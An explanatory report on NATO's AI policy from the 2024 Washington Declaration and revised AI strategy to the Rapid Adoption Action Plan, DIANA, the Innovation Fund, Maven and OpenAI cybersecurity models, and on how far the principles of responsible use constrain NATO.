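# NATO's 2024 Washington Summit Declaration and revised AI strategy

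## What did NATO's leaders agree about AI in July 2024, and what does the revised strategy say?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, founded in 1949. On 10 July 2024 its leaders met in Washington for the alliance's 75th anniversary and issued a joint statement, the Washington Summit Declaration. On the same day NATO published a summary of its revised strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), which updates a strategy from October 2021. The declaration deals mostly with Russia, Ukraine and conventional defence, and uses the words "artificial intelligence" once. Most of the substance on AI is in the strategy summary, which has twenty short paragraphs.

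NATO calls its member states the Allies. They own nearly all of the alliance's forces and buy nearly all of its equipment. The NATO Enterprise is much smaller and consists of the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies.

### How NATO decides, and what its decisions bind

NATO makes decisions by consensus, which means that members consult, without voting, until they reach a decision all of them can accept. According to NATO, the same rule applies in the North Atlantic Council, its main political body, and in every committee below it. The founding treaty contains no such rule. According to the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI (2024), it developed through practice and became a core part of how the alliance works. Some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003, after the Allies had disagreed over Iraq, but it survived. Any of the 32 governments can therefore hold up a sentence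 it dislikes, which probably explains some of the vagueness in the AI texts.

A summit declaration is politically but not legally binding on governments. The closest thing to a judicial ruling on this concerns an earlier NATO text, the Strategic Concept that leaders approved at the April 1999 Washington summit. The PDS group in the German parliament argued that the government should have obtained parliament's consent first, as it must for a treaty. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2001) rejected the application. It held that a document is a treaty if the states meant to bind themselves in law, and that its title and form do not settle the question. The 1999 text had no ratification clause, which suggested it was not a treaty but did not prove it. The court called the text a "consensus paper" and gave more weight to its content, which was mostly analysis of the security situation and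 declarations of intention "too general to create" treaty obligations.

The judges applied German constitutional law to the 1999 Concept and did not rule on the 2024 declaration. Their reasoning applies fairly easily to the AI lines of 2024, which are at least as general as the Concept and do not call for ratification. The court left open whether such a text could still affect how states interpret the North Atlantic Treaty. For AI, the obvious provision to consider would be Article 3, under which members maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack, but that article lets each government choose the means. JURIST's *Spain rejects NATO's 5% defense spending guideline* (2025) explains that even the target of spending 2% of national income on defence is a political benchmark with no treaty force.

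Political commitments can still have effects, because governments have to account for themselves to one another, but how much effect depends on the follow-up. Perot (2025) examined the spending targets that leaders set at The Hague a year after Washington and found that annual reporting was the only enforcement mechanism, and that national parliaments would still decide defence budgets. Perot also noted that NATO leaders usually write "we" to show unanimity. At The Hague they switched to "Allies", which let Spain maintain that the target did not cover every member. The 2024 AI passage uses the usual "we", so no government can claim an exemption on the same grounds, though the passage does not settle who has to do the work.

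The Allies themselves have to carry out most of the revised strategy. The NATO Enterprise can draft standards, arrange trials and buy software for its own headquarters, but it cannot order a national army to field or withdraw an AI system. In the strategy, NATO describes its own role as a "platform between Allies" for exchanging information and good practice. The 32 defence ministries and the parliaments that fund them must deliver any AI the strategy calls for in tanks, aircraft or national command systems.

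### The wording of the Washington Declaration

NATO's *Washington Summit Declaration* (2024) has 38 numbered paragraphs, and three of them matter here.

Paragraph 7 is a long list of measures to modernise collective defence. In an item prioritising munitions and air and missile defence, the leaders also said they were speeding up the integration of new technologies, "including through a plan to improve technology adoption". The commitment is limited to that sentence, which includes no name or date for the plan and no reference to AI.

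In paragraph 14, the leaders agreed to keep developing their capacity to analyse and counter hostile disinformation and misinformation. The paragraph does not mention AI, and neither do the later passages on Russian and Chinese disinformation. The only NATO commitment on AI-generated propaganda from that day is in the strategy.

The declaration mentions AI by name in paragraph 33, where the leaders promised to implement the revised AI strategy, along with new strategies for quantum technology and biotechnology. They also promised to "further promote principles of responsible use", which is a weaker commitment than applying them, and to build on the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) and the NATO Innovation Fund. DIANA supports start-ups and runs a network of accelerators and test centres. The fund is a one-billion-euro venture capital fund for defence and dual-use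 (civilian and military) technology. Only 24 of the 32 Allies back the fund, although the leaders of all 32 promised to build on it.

The declaration sets no deadline or budget for anything to do with AI, so paragraph 33 gives outsiders no figure to check. Leaders were more exact in the pledge to Ukraine attached to the same declaration. They named a minimum of 40 billion euros within the next year, though they took national budget procedures into account, and required Allies to report twice a year on what they had delivered.

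The declaration also does not mention the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which writers often credit to the Washington summit. The confusion is understandable, because a separate annual report on emerging technologies set the direction for a plan of that name in July 2024, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* web page, last updated on 30 November 2026. Leaders endorsed the finished plan at The Hague in June 2025.

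### The 2021 strategy and its six principles

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021. AI was one of seven technologies that the Allies had singled out for their military importance. The others included quantum technologies, hypersonic weapons and autonomy, which was listed separately from AI. NATO published only a summary of the strategy (NATO, 2021), as it later did with the revised version.

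The summary starts from the observation that companies and universities lead the development of AI, so that armed forces have to work with them. It also contains a few practical undertakings. NATO would assess risks or impacts before it deployed AI, test centres would develop good practice for Allies, and Allies and NATO would protect their AI from manipulation and sabotage. But its lasting contribution is the six Principles of Responsible Use, to which NATO and the Allies committed themselves for the AI applications that they develop or consider deploying:

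- **Lawfulness:** Allies and NATO develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** People exercise appropriate judgment and care in developing and using AI, and a clear line of human responsibility makes it possible to hold someone to account.
- **Explainability and traceability:** AI applications are understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree, with methods, sources and procedures that NATO or national authorities can review.
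- **Reliability:** Each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life.
- **Governability:** Applications serve their intended functions, allow appropriate interaction between human and machine, and let people detect unintended consequences and disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation:** Allies and NATO take active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and in data sets.

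Three of the six definitions depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", but the summary doesn't say what counts as appropriate. Two Allies could both accept the governability principle and still disagree about how closely an operator has to supervise a drone. The principle requires the ability to intervene, but not human approval of each action beforehand.

The Allies also made the principles a "baseline" that leaves existing national and international obligations unchanged. Some Allies already had their own principles. The US Defense Department had adopted five ethical principles for AI the year before, and NATO's six strongly reflect them, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). That resemblance probably made consensus easier. The revised strategy of 2024 kept all six principles under the same names, and its summary proposes no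 amendments to them.

### Why generative AI prompted a revision

NATO updated its AI strategy after only about three years because of generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound on request. Defence ministers had agreed the first strategy about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In its announcement of the revision, NATO (2024) named generative AI and AI-enabled information tools as the advances it had taken into account.

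NATO's published summary of the 2024 strategy opens with generative AI, which it says can produce convincing material at "near-limitless volume". It then says that NATO considers it vital to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Breaking Defense noted at the time that the summary was optimistic but did not explain what NATO should use generative AI for. Its reporters had to turn to the United States for examples, such as a chatbot that the Air Force deployed in June 2024 and a secure one that the intelligence agencies began using in May.

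There was also a conceptual reason to revise the strategy. The 2024 summary separates narrow AI, which does a specific task, from frontier or foundation models, which can do many complex ones, and NATO acknowledges that the two differ in their risks and in who builds them. The 2021 principles fit the second kind less well. NATO defines reliability as testing an application within explicit and well-defined uses. A developer can list and test each use of software that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs, but a general-purpose language model has no natural limit on its uses. An armed force would have to set that limit in its own rules, by permitting the model only for certain jobs. The summary does not explore what the distinction between the two kinds of AI means for the principles.

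NATO also listed concerns that were not in the 2021 summary. Good-quality public data for training AI may be running short. AI that needs a lot of computing power also needs a lot of energy. Armed forces that adopt civilian products face technical and governance problems that the makers may never have had to consider.

### Four aims, slightly reworded

Both versions of the strategy have four aims, and the differences are easy to miss. The aim of leading by example and encouraging responsible development and use has the same wording in both.

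On adoption, the 2021 version referred to "proposals for AI Use Cases, new structures, and new programmes". The 2024 version refers to "the delivery of AI Use Cases" and no longer mentions the structures and programmes, most likely because NATO had set them up in the meantime. Foreign ministers endorsed DIANA's charter in April 2022, and defence ministers approved a review board for data and AI that October. The 2024 version also raises interoperability, the ability of different countries' systems to work together, to "a key element", and adds managing the related risks to the aim of protecting the alliance's own AI.

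The fourth aim changed most. In 2021 NATO wanted to guard against "malicious use of AI by state and non-state actors". The 2024 version refers to "adversarial use of AI" and does not specify the actors. NATO's public texts give no reason for the change. On a plain reading, the new term is wider in one respect, because it covers an enemy army's use of AI to plan its logistics, which one would not normally call malicious. The term is also more ambiguous, because in computer science an "adversarial" input is one designed to fool an AI system, and the 2024 summary puts both interference with Allied AI and hostile uses of AI under a single heading.

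NATO's web page of November 2026 restates the four aims more loosely. It lists accelerating adoption first and responsible use second, the reverse of the order in both strategies, and replaces protecting the alliance's own technology and managing its risks with supporting the development of innovative AI. A web page does not amend a strategy that leaders endorsed, so it would be a mistake to read much into these changes, but they may fairly indicate where the emphasis has moved.

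### Nine outcomes

The revised strategy has nine outcomes, the results NATO wants to see, which sit below its aims. The first strategy had six. NATO explains in the 2024 summary that it updated the old outcomes and added new ones, but it doesn't mark which are which, and neither summary lists the original six. The best available comparison is to look for each outcome's counterpart in the public text of 2021.

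| Purpose | Outcome in 2024 | Closest match in the 2021 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Putting AI to use | More AI use cases and specific requirements for the NATO Enterprise | Proposals for use cases |
| | Measurable steps to integrate AI into Allied capabilities, through the NATO Defence Planning Process | None |
| | A workforce across the alliance that is ready for AI | A capable workforce of NATO's own specialists |
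| | Growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance | Interoperability as a general goal |
| Making its use responsible | More standards, assessment templates and review processes | Good practice and security certification |
| | Key elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI | National test centres that "could support" NATO |
| | A larger part in shaping international norms and standards | Work with bodies that set AI standards |
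| Understanding the technology | All-round monitoring of trends in AI and data, including use by adversaries | Regular dialogue with technology companies |
| | Measures to deal with the convergence of AI and other emerging technologies | None |

On this evidence, the outcomes on defence planning and convergence are the most likely to be new. The monitoring outcome may also be new, since a dialogue with companies differs from systematic monitoring. This is all uncertain, because a topic missing from the 2021 summary may have been in the full document, and NATO had already said in its 2021 press release that AI matters most in combination with technologies such as autonomy and biotechnology.

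The outcome on defence planning is potentially the most consequential of the nine. Most of the others concern NATO's own bodies, shared knowledge or common standards, but this one affects national forces. It works through the NATO Defence Planning Process, the existing procedure by which the alliance sets the military capabilities it asks each Ally to provide. These targets are set on a four-year cycle, and by Perot's account ministers approved the latest set on 5 June 2025. AI commitments that missed that round may have to wait until 2029.

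The revised strategy strengthened its language most on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system works as specified and suits its purpose. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2021 strategy said test centres "could" support NATO, while the 2024 version says the alliance "will" use a network of them. DIANA's network already had 182 affiliated test centres by March 2024. NATO now wants Allied facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and whether it complies with the six principles. Compliance is harder to determine than safety because the principles rely so heavily on the word "appropriate". NATO concedes in the summary that it still needs a better picture of which laboratories, skilled testers and certification services are available.

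Six of the nine outcomes call for an increase, such as a growing range, a deeper understanding or an increasingly capable workforce. The summary gives no starting level for any of them, so almost any activity would count as progress. The defence planning outcome does call for "measurable steps", but the summary doesn't specify how to measure them.

### What the public summary leaves out

The summary does not mention autonomous weapons or address whether a machine may select and attack a target. The closest it comes is a remark that accountability in human-machine teaming deserves attention. This is partly because NATO treats autonomy as a separate technology area, for which defence ministers endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan in October 2022. The 32 member governments may also have been unable to agree on much more, though the public record does not show whether anyone tried. The six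 principles apply to AI that selects targets as they do to every other application, but the revised strategy adds nothing specific about it.

Like the declaration, the summary also has no deadlines or budget, and it mostly does not assign the outcomes to particular bodies. It refers to potential adversaries and strategic competitors without naming Russia or China, although the leaders named both at length in the declaration. It does not mention the war in Ukraine, although the leaders wrote in paragraph 33 of the declaration that they were closely monitoring the technology in use on the battlefields there.

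Some of this may be in the full strategy. Breaking Defense reported in July 2024 that NATO had not released it, and no release seems to have followed. The web page of November 2026 still presents the 2021 and 2024 strategies together as current policy, and its detailed timeline does not list a fuller text. On the same page, NATO refers to "publishing" the revised strategy in July 2024, although it published only the summary. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Allies set themselves dates, sums of money or rules on weapons in the unpublished part.

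## How did NATO plan to adopt new technology faster, and what has come of it?

NATO leaders endorsed the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) on 25 June 2025, about a year after promising a plan on technology adoption at the Washington summit. It aims to bring new technological products into Allied forces "in general" within 24 months. The plan covers all kinds of new technology and does not mention AI by name. AI falls under it as one of NATO's nine current priority technology areas, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026).

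NATO says it needs the plan because companies now develop products faster than Allies can buy them, integrate them and rewrite their military doctrine. Many are non-traditional suppliers, meaning technology firms, start-ups and smaller businesses outside the established defence industry. The war in Ukraine made the delay look dangerous. Davies reported in *NATO summit* that NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation said at a briefing that Russia had cut its product development cycle to as little as two to twelve weeks.

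### Buying, testing and matching

The plan has three parts, and the one on procurement requires the most of governments. Defence ministries traditionally write a detailed specification and wait for a contractor to build to it. Under the plan, Allies would describe a problem, let suppliers propose solutions and adjust as they learn. They would also remove contract terms that shut out newcomers and accept a higher risk that a purchase will fail. NATO contributes training courses for buyers and planners, and an Innovation Procurement Forum where officials compare methods. Through a voluntary partnership, several Allies could also jointly buy a product that one country's innovation agency had already chosen by competition, without holding another competition.

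The part on testing is meant to make new products less of a gamble for the buyer, and it relies on three tools:

- **Innovation Ranges** are permanent sites where companies can test products repeatedly in simulated real-world conditions.
- **Task Force X** puts fairly mature products into the field with deployed units, alongside conventional forces.
- **Innovation Badges** are for products that have come through such tests, so that a buyer in one country can find and trust something tested in another. One technology company told Euronews that NATO's "stamp of approval" had helped it work with governments, as Davies reported.

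To match products to military needs, NATO pledged to share priorities from its defence planning process with national innovation agencies. It also pledged to set up a Front Door for Industry, a single point of contact for companies that don't know which NATO body to approach.

### The 24 months, worked through

Suppose a navy wants AI software that finds mines in sonar images. The 24 months start when the navy identifies the need. Market research should take about 3 months and produce a shortlist. Testing and integration should be finished within 12 months of finding the candidates, so by month 15. That leaves about 9 months for everything else, such as securing the money, negotiating the contract, clearing the software for classified networks and training crews. Some of this can overlap with testing, but a navy that just misses an annual budget round could wait more than 9 months for the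 next one.

Twenty-four months is also a long time for AI. The developer will probably have replaced the shortlisted model well before the deadline, so the navy must either field old software or accept updates and decide how much to retest after each one. In the plan, NATO calls for "continuous, iterative" testing, which would suit AI, but sets no schedule for updates.

The plan qualifies all three time limits with "in general", and a footnote allows the 24 months to vary with a product's technological readiness and nature. The plan is also inconsistent about what has to happen by then. Its stated objective is to acquire and integrate a product within 24 months, but the procurement part calls only for Allies to acquire it and "begin integration". A navy with new software running on a single ship could claim to have met the second version. NATO's overview page omits "in general" and gives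 a flat maximum of 24 months, which is stricter than what leaders endorsed.

### What has happened to the new tools

The Innovation Ranges have moved fastest. NATO (2025) reported that Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden announced the first ones on 24 June 2025, a day before leaders endorsed the plan. A year later there were five pilot ranges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges*. The Finnish range held its first event in December 2025, on topics including resilient communications and AI-enabled decision support. In March 2026 companies and soldiers tested interceptor drones and electronic warfare equipment at a training area in Latvia. The Atlantic Council considers this early evidence that ranges can speed up adoption, but the evidence includes no purchases that followed from the tests. It also wants NATO to make access easier for small companies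 and to align standards and procurement rules, without which a successful test in Latvia may count for little in other countries.

Task Force X, which began in the Baltic Sea, was already running as a pilot when leaders endorsed the plan. In July 2026 NATO called the Baltic version "the first successful iteration", but did not explain what made it successful or say whether any Ally had bought the equipment. NATO's research vessel Alliance left Italy for the Arctic on 6 June 2026 to start a second version, according to a NATO newsletter, *Secretary General praises Norway's leadership in NATO and support for Ukraine*. AFCEA's *NATO Prioritizes Rapid Procurement, Industry Collaboration* (2026) reported that a third version, for uncrewed systems in the central Mediterranean, was in preparation that month.

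The procurement forum took longer. It first met on 25 June 2026, exactly a year after leaders endorsed the plan, for a day of talks among 151 participants, according to NCIA's *Allied procurement leaders convene at the inaugural NATO Allied Innovation Procurement Forum* (2026). NCIA is the NATO agency that buys and runs the alliance's communications and information systems. The forum will now meet once a year, which is infrequent for a plan with a two-year deadline.

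The Front Door for Industry is now a working web portal. In July 2026 NATO launched a pilot catalogue of new products that Allies could consider when they buy equipment. In its account of progress that month, NATO mentioned the catalogue, the ranges and Task Force X, but not the badges, and it does not seem to have announced that any badge has been awarded.

### How DIANA takes a company from idea to buyer

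DIANA is older than the plan and has the longest record. Each year it publishes challenges, such as operating drones in several domains or keeping communications working under jamming. Companies apply with a product that has at least passed laboratory tests. Those selected spend six months at an accelerator site and receive 100,000 euros. DIANA then picks a smaller group for a second stage, now called Mission Track, which gives each company up to 300,000 euros and help finding a military customer. Companies can use DIANA's affiliated test centres throughout, and some get extra money for tests. The *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), by NATO's independent auditors, sets out most of these terms.

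For the final step, purchase, DIANA offers a Rapid Adoption Service. An Ally can ask DIANA to award a research or prototype contract on its behalf and, if the prototype works, buy the product without a new competition. NATO DIANA (2025) gives the example of MyLanguage, a Californian company that entered through a 2024 DIANA challenge with a tool that translates speech between 23 languages without a network connection. DIANA's lawyers and the British defence ministry then wrote a specification, and by December 2025 a British military medical unit was trying the tool out. The route is promising, but the product was still on trial after a year or more.

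DIANA has grown a lot since it selected its first companies in November 2023. Albon's *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance* (2024) covers the first group to advance to the second stage. COVE's *NATO DIANA Announces 15 Innovators to Move Forward to Next Phase* and NATO DIANA (2026) give the figures for the two later intakes.

| Intake | Applications | Companies accepted | Advanced to second stage |
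|---|---|---|---|
| First, announced November 2023 | Over 1,300 | 44 | 10 |
| 2025 | Over 2,600 | 73 | 15 |
| 2026 | Over 3,600 | 150 | 15 |

DIANA accepted twice as many companies in 2026 as in 2025, while the number that advanced to the adoption stage stayed at 15. A company's chance of advancing therefore fell from about one in five to one in ten. DIANA may be right to be selective, but its larger intake has not yet produced more companies close to a sale.

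DIANA's physical network has changed less than NATO's announcements suggest. In March 2024 NATO announced 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centres, up from 11 and 90. In October 2025 DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA* (2025) counted 17 sites and quoted DIANA's interim head, James Appathurai, as saying he planned no more. Two months later NATO DIANA (2025) counted 16 sites and more than 200 test centres. NATO has not explained the drop from 23, and some of the announced sites may never have opened.

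The Washington Declaration set no target against which to measure this growth. The largest increase in sites and test centres came four months before the summit, so it cannot be credited to the declaration. After the summit, DIANA mainly expanded its intake, added test centres, and took on new work for particular customers. In July 2026, it chose ten companies for a challenge on military decision-making that it ran with NATO's operational command (NATO DIANA, 2026). In October, NATO announced an agreement that lets DIANA and Ukraine develop and test technology together (NATO, 2026).

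### What the auditors found

DIANA's spending rose from 9.4 million euros in 2023 to 24.5 million in 2024. In 2024 it awarded 7.4 million euros in 74 first-stage grants, 3 million in 10 second-stage grants, and about 1 million for testing. The auditors approved the accounts after DIANA corrected a material error in the first version, and they reported no misuse of money. But they criticised its oversight of the grants. DIANA paid companies in advance, did not require financial reports from them and had no right to audit them. Companies were supposed to provide proof of payment for the testing money, but they sent only their own invoices and nothing from the test centres. The auditors warned that this raised the risk of misuse or fraud.

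DIANA accepted the recommendations on grants and promised to require more financial reporting. It also defended its approach, noting that first-stage money mostly pays for taking part in the programme, which DIANA monitors closely, and that second-stage money already comes in instalments tied to milestones. It argued that an accepted test report shows that the test took place. This defence is reasonable for small sums, but DIANA now accepts 150 companies a year, so its first-stage grants alone will come to about 15 million euros a year.

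This was a financial audit, and the auditors did not examine how many products reached armed forces. GovConExec comes closest to a count, reporting that Allies have adopted, or tested in operational settings, "more than 25" DIANA-supported technologies. That figure is of little use for judging adoption because it would count a one-afternoon trial the same as a fleet-wide purchase. DIANA has accepted 267 companies across its three intakes.

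The individual deals that DIANA has publicised appear to be for early-stage work. The British contract is for a trial. The Dutch defence ministry's June 2025 contract with the underwater robotics company Lobster Robotics is for prototyping, according to NATO DIANA's *DIANA at the NATO Summit*. The Canadian defence research agency's contract with HonuWorx, which designs equipment for deep water, is for research and development, according to NATO DIANA. Responding to critics who thought that too little had reached users, Appathurai told DSEI Gateway that companies had won a range of government contracts and that some now worked with, or belonged to, large defence firms. Without a list of purchases, it is hard to say that the critics were wrong.

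### The NATO Innovation Fund

The NATO Innovation Fund invests in companies instead of giving them grants. It will invest its money over 15 years, and AI is one of its fields. According to NATO, the fund is supposed to give priority to companies that have been through DIANA, but it can invest in others. By June 2025 it had looked at more than 2,000 start-ups and invested in 12, according to Davies.

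The NATO Innovation Fund's best-known investment is Tekever, a Portuguese drone maker. In *Time to Supercharge Europe's Innovation Ecosystem*, Hommels and Murray (2025) wrote that Tekever's aircraft had flown over 10,000 operational hours in Ukraine and that the company had reached a valuation of a billion dollars. They were then the fund's chair and vice chair, so they had good reason to pick their strongest example. The flight hours are good evidence that the aircraft work in a war. But Ukraine is not a NATO member, so the hours are little evidence of whether NATO governments buy faster than they used to.

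On 4 November 2026 the North Atlantic Council met the fund's leaders to discuss how to strengthen innovation in defence and security (NATO, 2026). Ari Jónsson, the fund's president, and Murray, by then its chair, briefed the Allied representatives. The Brussels Times' *NATO's €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (2026) reports that the head of the rocket company Isar Aerospace and a co-founder of the investment firm Expeditions Fund also spoke, but it does not report a decision.

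Canada joined the fund on 21 November as its 25th member and the first from North America. The United States is still not a member. Dina (2026), in *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*, calculated that Canada's contribution takes total commitments past 1.1 billion euros, and noted that Canada first announced its intention to join in 2023. In the announcement by Canada's Department of National Defence, *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026), Jónsson called faster adoption "the next step" for the start-ups, which suggests that he no longer thinks money is the main obstacle. DIANA's general counsel, Thomas McSorley, made a similar point a year earlier in Innovation Origins' *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* (2025), saying that nobody doubted the technology, the funding or the need, and that "the real challenge is connecting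 supply and demand".

### The Scale-Up Package of July 2026

At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO leaders endorsed an Innovation Scale-Up Package, which covers the stage after a successful trial. A start-up with a good prototype may have no large order, loan or factory, and each is hard to get without the others.

NATO published its first public list of the capabilities it wants companies to work on. The five areas are the effectiveness of large land forces, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical treatment and evacuation, and logistics. AI is not among them because the list names military problems and leaves the choice of technology open. Allies also agreed to link new trials to a contracting route identified beforehand. If they do, this could be the most useful part of the package, because companies would know before a trial how it might lead to a sale.

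The leaders called on banks, pension funds and other investors to "significantly increase" the share of their capital that goes to such companies over the next three years. They also set up the NATO Engine, an online platform that introduces companies to manufacturers with spare capacity. It began as a pilot that month, and NATO takes no part in the resulting contracts. The Engine will probably help drone makers more than AI companies, because software doesn't have to be made in a factory.

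Allies also promised to "aim to grow the proportion" of new technological products among those their forces adopt. That is the right thing to measure, but NATO published neither the current proportion nor a target. Leaders did give figures for other plans at the same summit, announcing more than 40 billion dollars over five years for defence against drones and a fivefold increase in drone operators by the end of 2027.

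### Can NATO make its members buy faster?

NATO cannot compel Allies to adopt technology faster, and it more or less concedes this in the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which offers them "recommendations, best practices and shared objectives" and makes them responsible for carrying it out. Shared market research, joint purchases and mutual recognition of certificates are voluntary. Allies promised "adequate resources", but in accordance with national budget processes. Hommels and Murray overstated the plan's force when they wrote that it "requires" member states to create new ways of adopting technology. They argued more convincingly that founders will keep up their pace only if governments buy faster and at scale.

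NATO responds that the deadline is realistic. An official told the UK Defence Journal that armed forces can acquire commercial off-the-shelf products in six to nine months, so 24 months can even be too long, while experimental fields such as quantum technology will need more time. He cited "empirical data" and evidence "that this works", but gave no figures. His argument shows that a willing government can meet the deadline with a suitable product, but he said less about whether governments will be willing, which is the objection. On AI, he said only that integration was progressing case by case.

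Other NATO officials have been less confident. Claudio Palestini, who heads innovation and technology adoption at NATO headquarters, told a conference in June 2026 that NATO sometimes awards contracts based on requirements that are "perhaps obsolete", AFCEA reported. Raffaele Rotella of NCIA told the same conference that the alliance was taking up AI "faster than many assume, but not yet fast enough". As an example of fast adoption, he cited the Maven Smart System, which NATO acquired for its own command. NATO can apparently move quickly when it is the buyer, but its own purchases are a small part of what the plan is meant to change.

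It is too early to call the plan a failure. Even for a need that an Ally identified on the day leaders endorsed the plan, the 24 months would run until 25 June 2027. But progress through the intermediate steps should already be visible. For the same need, the 3 months of market research would have ended in September 2025, and the 12 months of testing and integration in September 2026. NATO could ask Allies how many products have reached these steps and publish the total, but the plan does not require them to report it, and no such count appears to be public.

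## Do NATO's principles of responsible use constrain how it uses AI?

NATO's six principles probably have some influence on how its staff buy and run AI, but there seems to be no public example of the principles stopping or changing a project. NATO has a review board and a self-assessment procedure, but it does not appear to have published any assessment results. The principles leave each member state to decide when a machine may use lethal force.

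### The review board and its tools

The Data and AI Review Board, which defence ministers approved in October 2022, is supposed to put the principles into practice. Each Ally nominates one member, who can come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO asked the board to write standards and toolkits and to give Allies a forum to compare methods.

Within the NATO Enterprise, the people who run an AI project periodically assess their own compliance with the six principles. The board was also to write a certification standard, which NATO bodies would have to follow once it came out. NATO specified a process standard, which covers how a team builds and manages a system. Such a standard can require a team to test its software and record the results, but it would not normally set a pass mark, such as a maximum error rate.

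Self-assessment is a fairly weak check, because project leaders have an interest in passing. The board's listed functions do not include blocking a purchase, and NATO told it not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. Allies can choose whether to use the toolkits at home. One reason for this light design is that project teams know their systems best. Another is that the 30 governments then in NATO would probably not have agreed to a board that could veto their projects. NATO also argued that responsible practices would make systems more reliable and so more useful in war.

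The board started work on the certification standard in February 2023 and was due to finish it by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). No finished version seems to be public. Five months after that deadline, Nguyen's slides from NATO headquarters, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (2024), still described standards, assessments and toolkits as the board's job. The slides list the board's creation as a 2022 milestone but include no certification standard among the 2023 milestones. NATO may have finished the standard later and kept it internal. Nguyen also acknowledged that AI was developing faster than rules and standards for it.

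The revised 2024 strategy added a promise of alliance-wide testing. The buildings and equipment largely exist, since DIANA has more than 200 affiliated test centres. But NATO does not seem to have published a method for testing AI against the principles, or a list of laboratories qualified to do it.

A method for checking whether a system meets NATO's principles would be hard to write. A laboratory can measure reliability by running software on thousands of images with known answers, and it can check part of governability by testing the off switch. Lawfulness is harder to test because the same target-recognition software could contribute to both lawful and unlawful attacks. Responsibility depends on how a headquarters organises its staff. For at least these two principles, someone has to review the system where it is in use, which a test centre cannot do in advance.

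### The Maven Smart System

The best-known AI system that NATO has bought for itself is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency, completed the purchase in March 2025 for staff in Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. Maven combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, and applies AI to them, including large language models. It is meant to help officers follow a battle, identify targets and plan. NATO said the purchase took only six months from the stated requirement, making it one of the fastest in its history. It did not disclose the price.

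Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because officers decide what to do with its output, but the principles still matter. If the software flags a building as a possible target, the principle of explainability and traceability implies that an officer can find out which images and reports led to that result. An officer who can't do so and has hundreds of suggestions to review may approve them almost automatically.

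Under the board's procedure, whoever owns the Maven project should have completed a self-assessment. NATO does not appear to have confirmed that this happened. Six months is long enough for a serious review, so the speed of the purchase is not evidence that NATO skipped one. NATO has good reason to keep the details secret, because an enemy would benefit from knowing the conditions in which Maven makes mistakes. But it could confirm that a review took place, and say who carried it out, without revealing those conditions.

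### OpenAI's cybersecurity models

Techzine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was exploring a contract with NATO, which had not responded to a request for comment. On 17 November OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was working with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. They get access through Daybreak, an OpenAI programme for approved defenders, who use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test fixes.

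NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output. Tokens are the fragments of words or code that a language model processes. This is a lot of use for a new tool, but the figure does not measure how effective the tool is at defense, as Sky TG24 points out in *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026). Dylan Browne, who heads NCIA, called such models a generational leap in cybersecurity. He also said that wider use would help the agency control costs, compare competing products and make procurement decisions, according to Zorz in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). NATO therefore seems to be using the models heavily while still working out what it wants to buy.

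The best public evidence on reliability comes from the European Union. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its emergency response team, CERT-EU, used several advanced models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. Zorz reported that the software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it does not measure how many flaws the models missed, which matters at least as much to a defender. NATO has published no comparable figures for its own networks.

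The only assurance about NATO's principles is a general one from a supplier. Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak* reported that OpenAI had stressed its commitment to NATO's principle of responsible and secure AI use. Neither OpenAI nor NATO appears to have described a review of whether the models meet it. OpenAI also has its own National Security Principles, and said when it published them that it had brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgment. Some of the practical limits on NATO's use of OpenAI's cybersecurity models may therefore come from the company, which also decides who counts as an approved defender.

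The principle of governability seems to have influenced training. At Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations. According to Sky TG24, they worked alongside the agents as operators, and the training emphasised human oversight.

### Has NATO's commitment weakened?

NATO's wording on the principles has become looser since 2021.

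| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | First AI strategy | Allies and NATO "commit to ensuring" that their AI applications follow the principles |
| July 2024 | Washington Declaration | Leaders will "further promote principles of responsible use" |
| January 2026 | Alliance Digital Strategy | NATO will promote and accelerate AI "with consideration for" the principles |
| July 2026 | Ankara declaration | Leaders are "adopting powerful AI models"; no mention of the principles |

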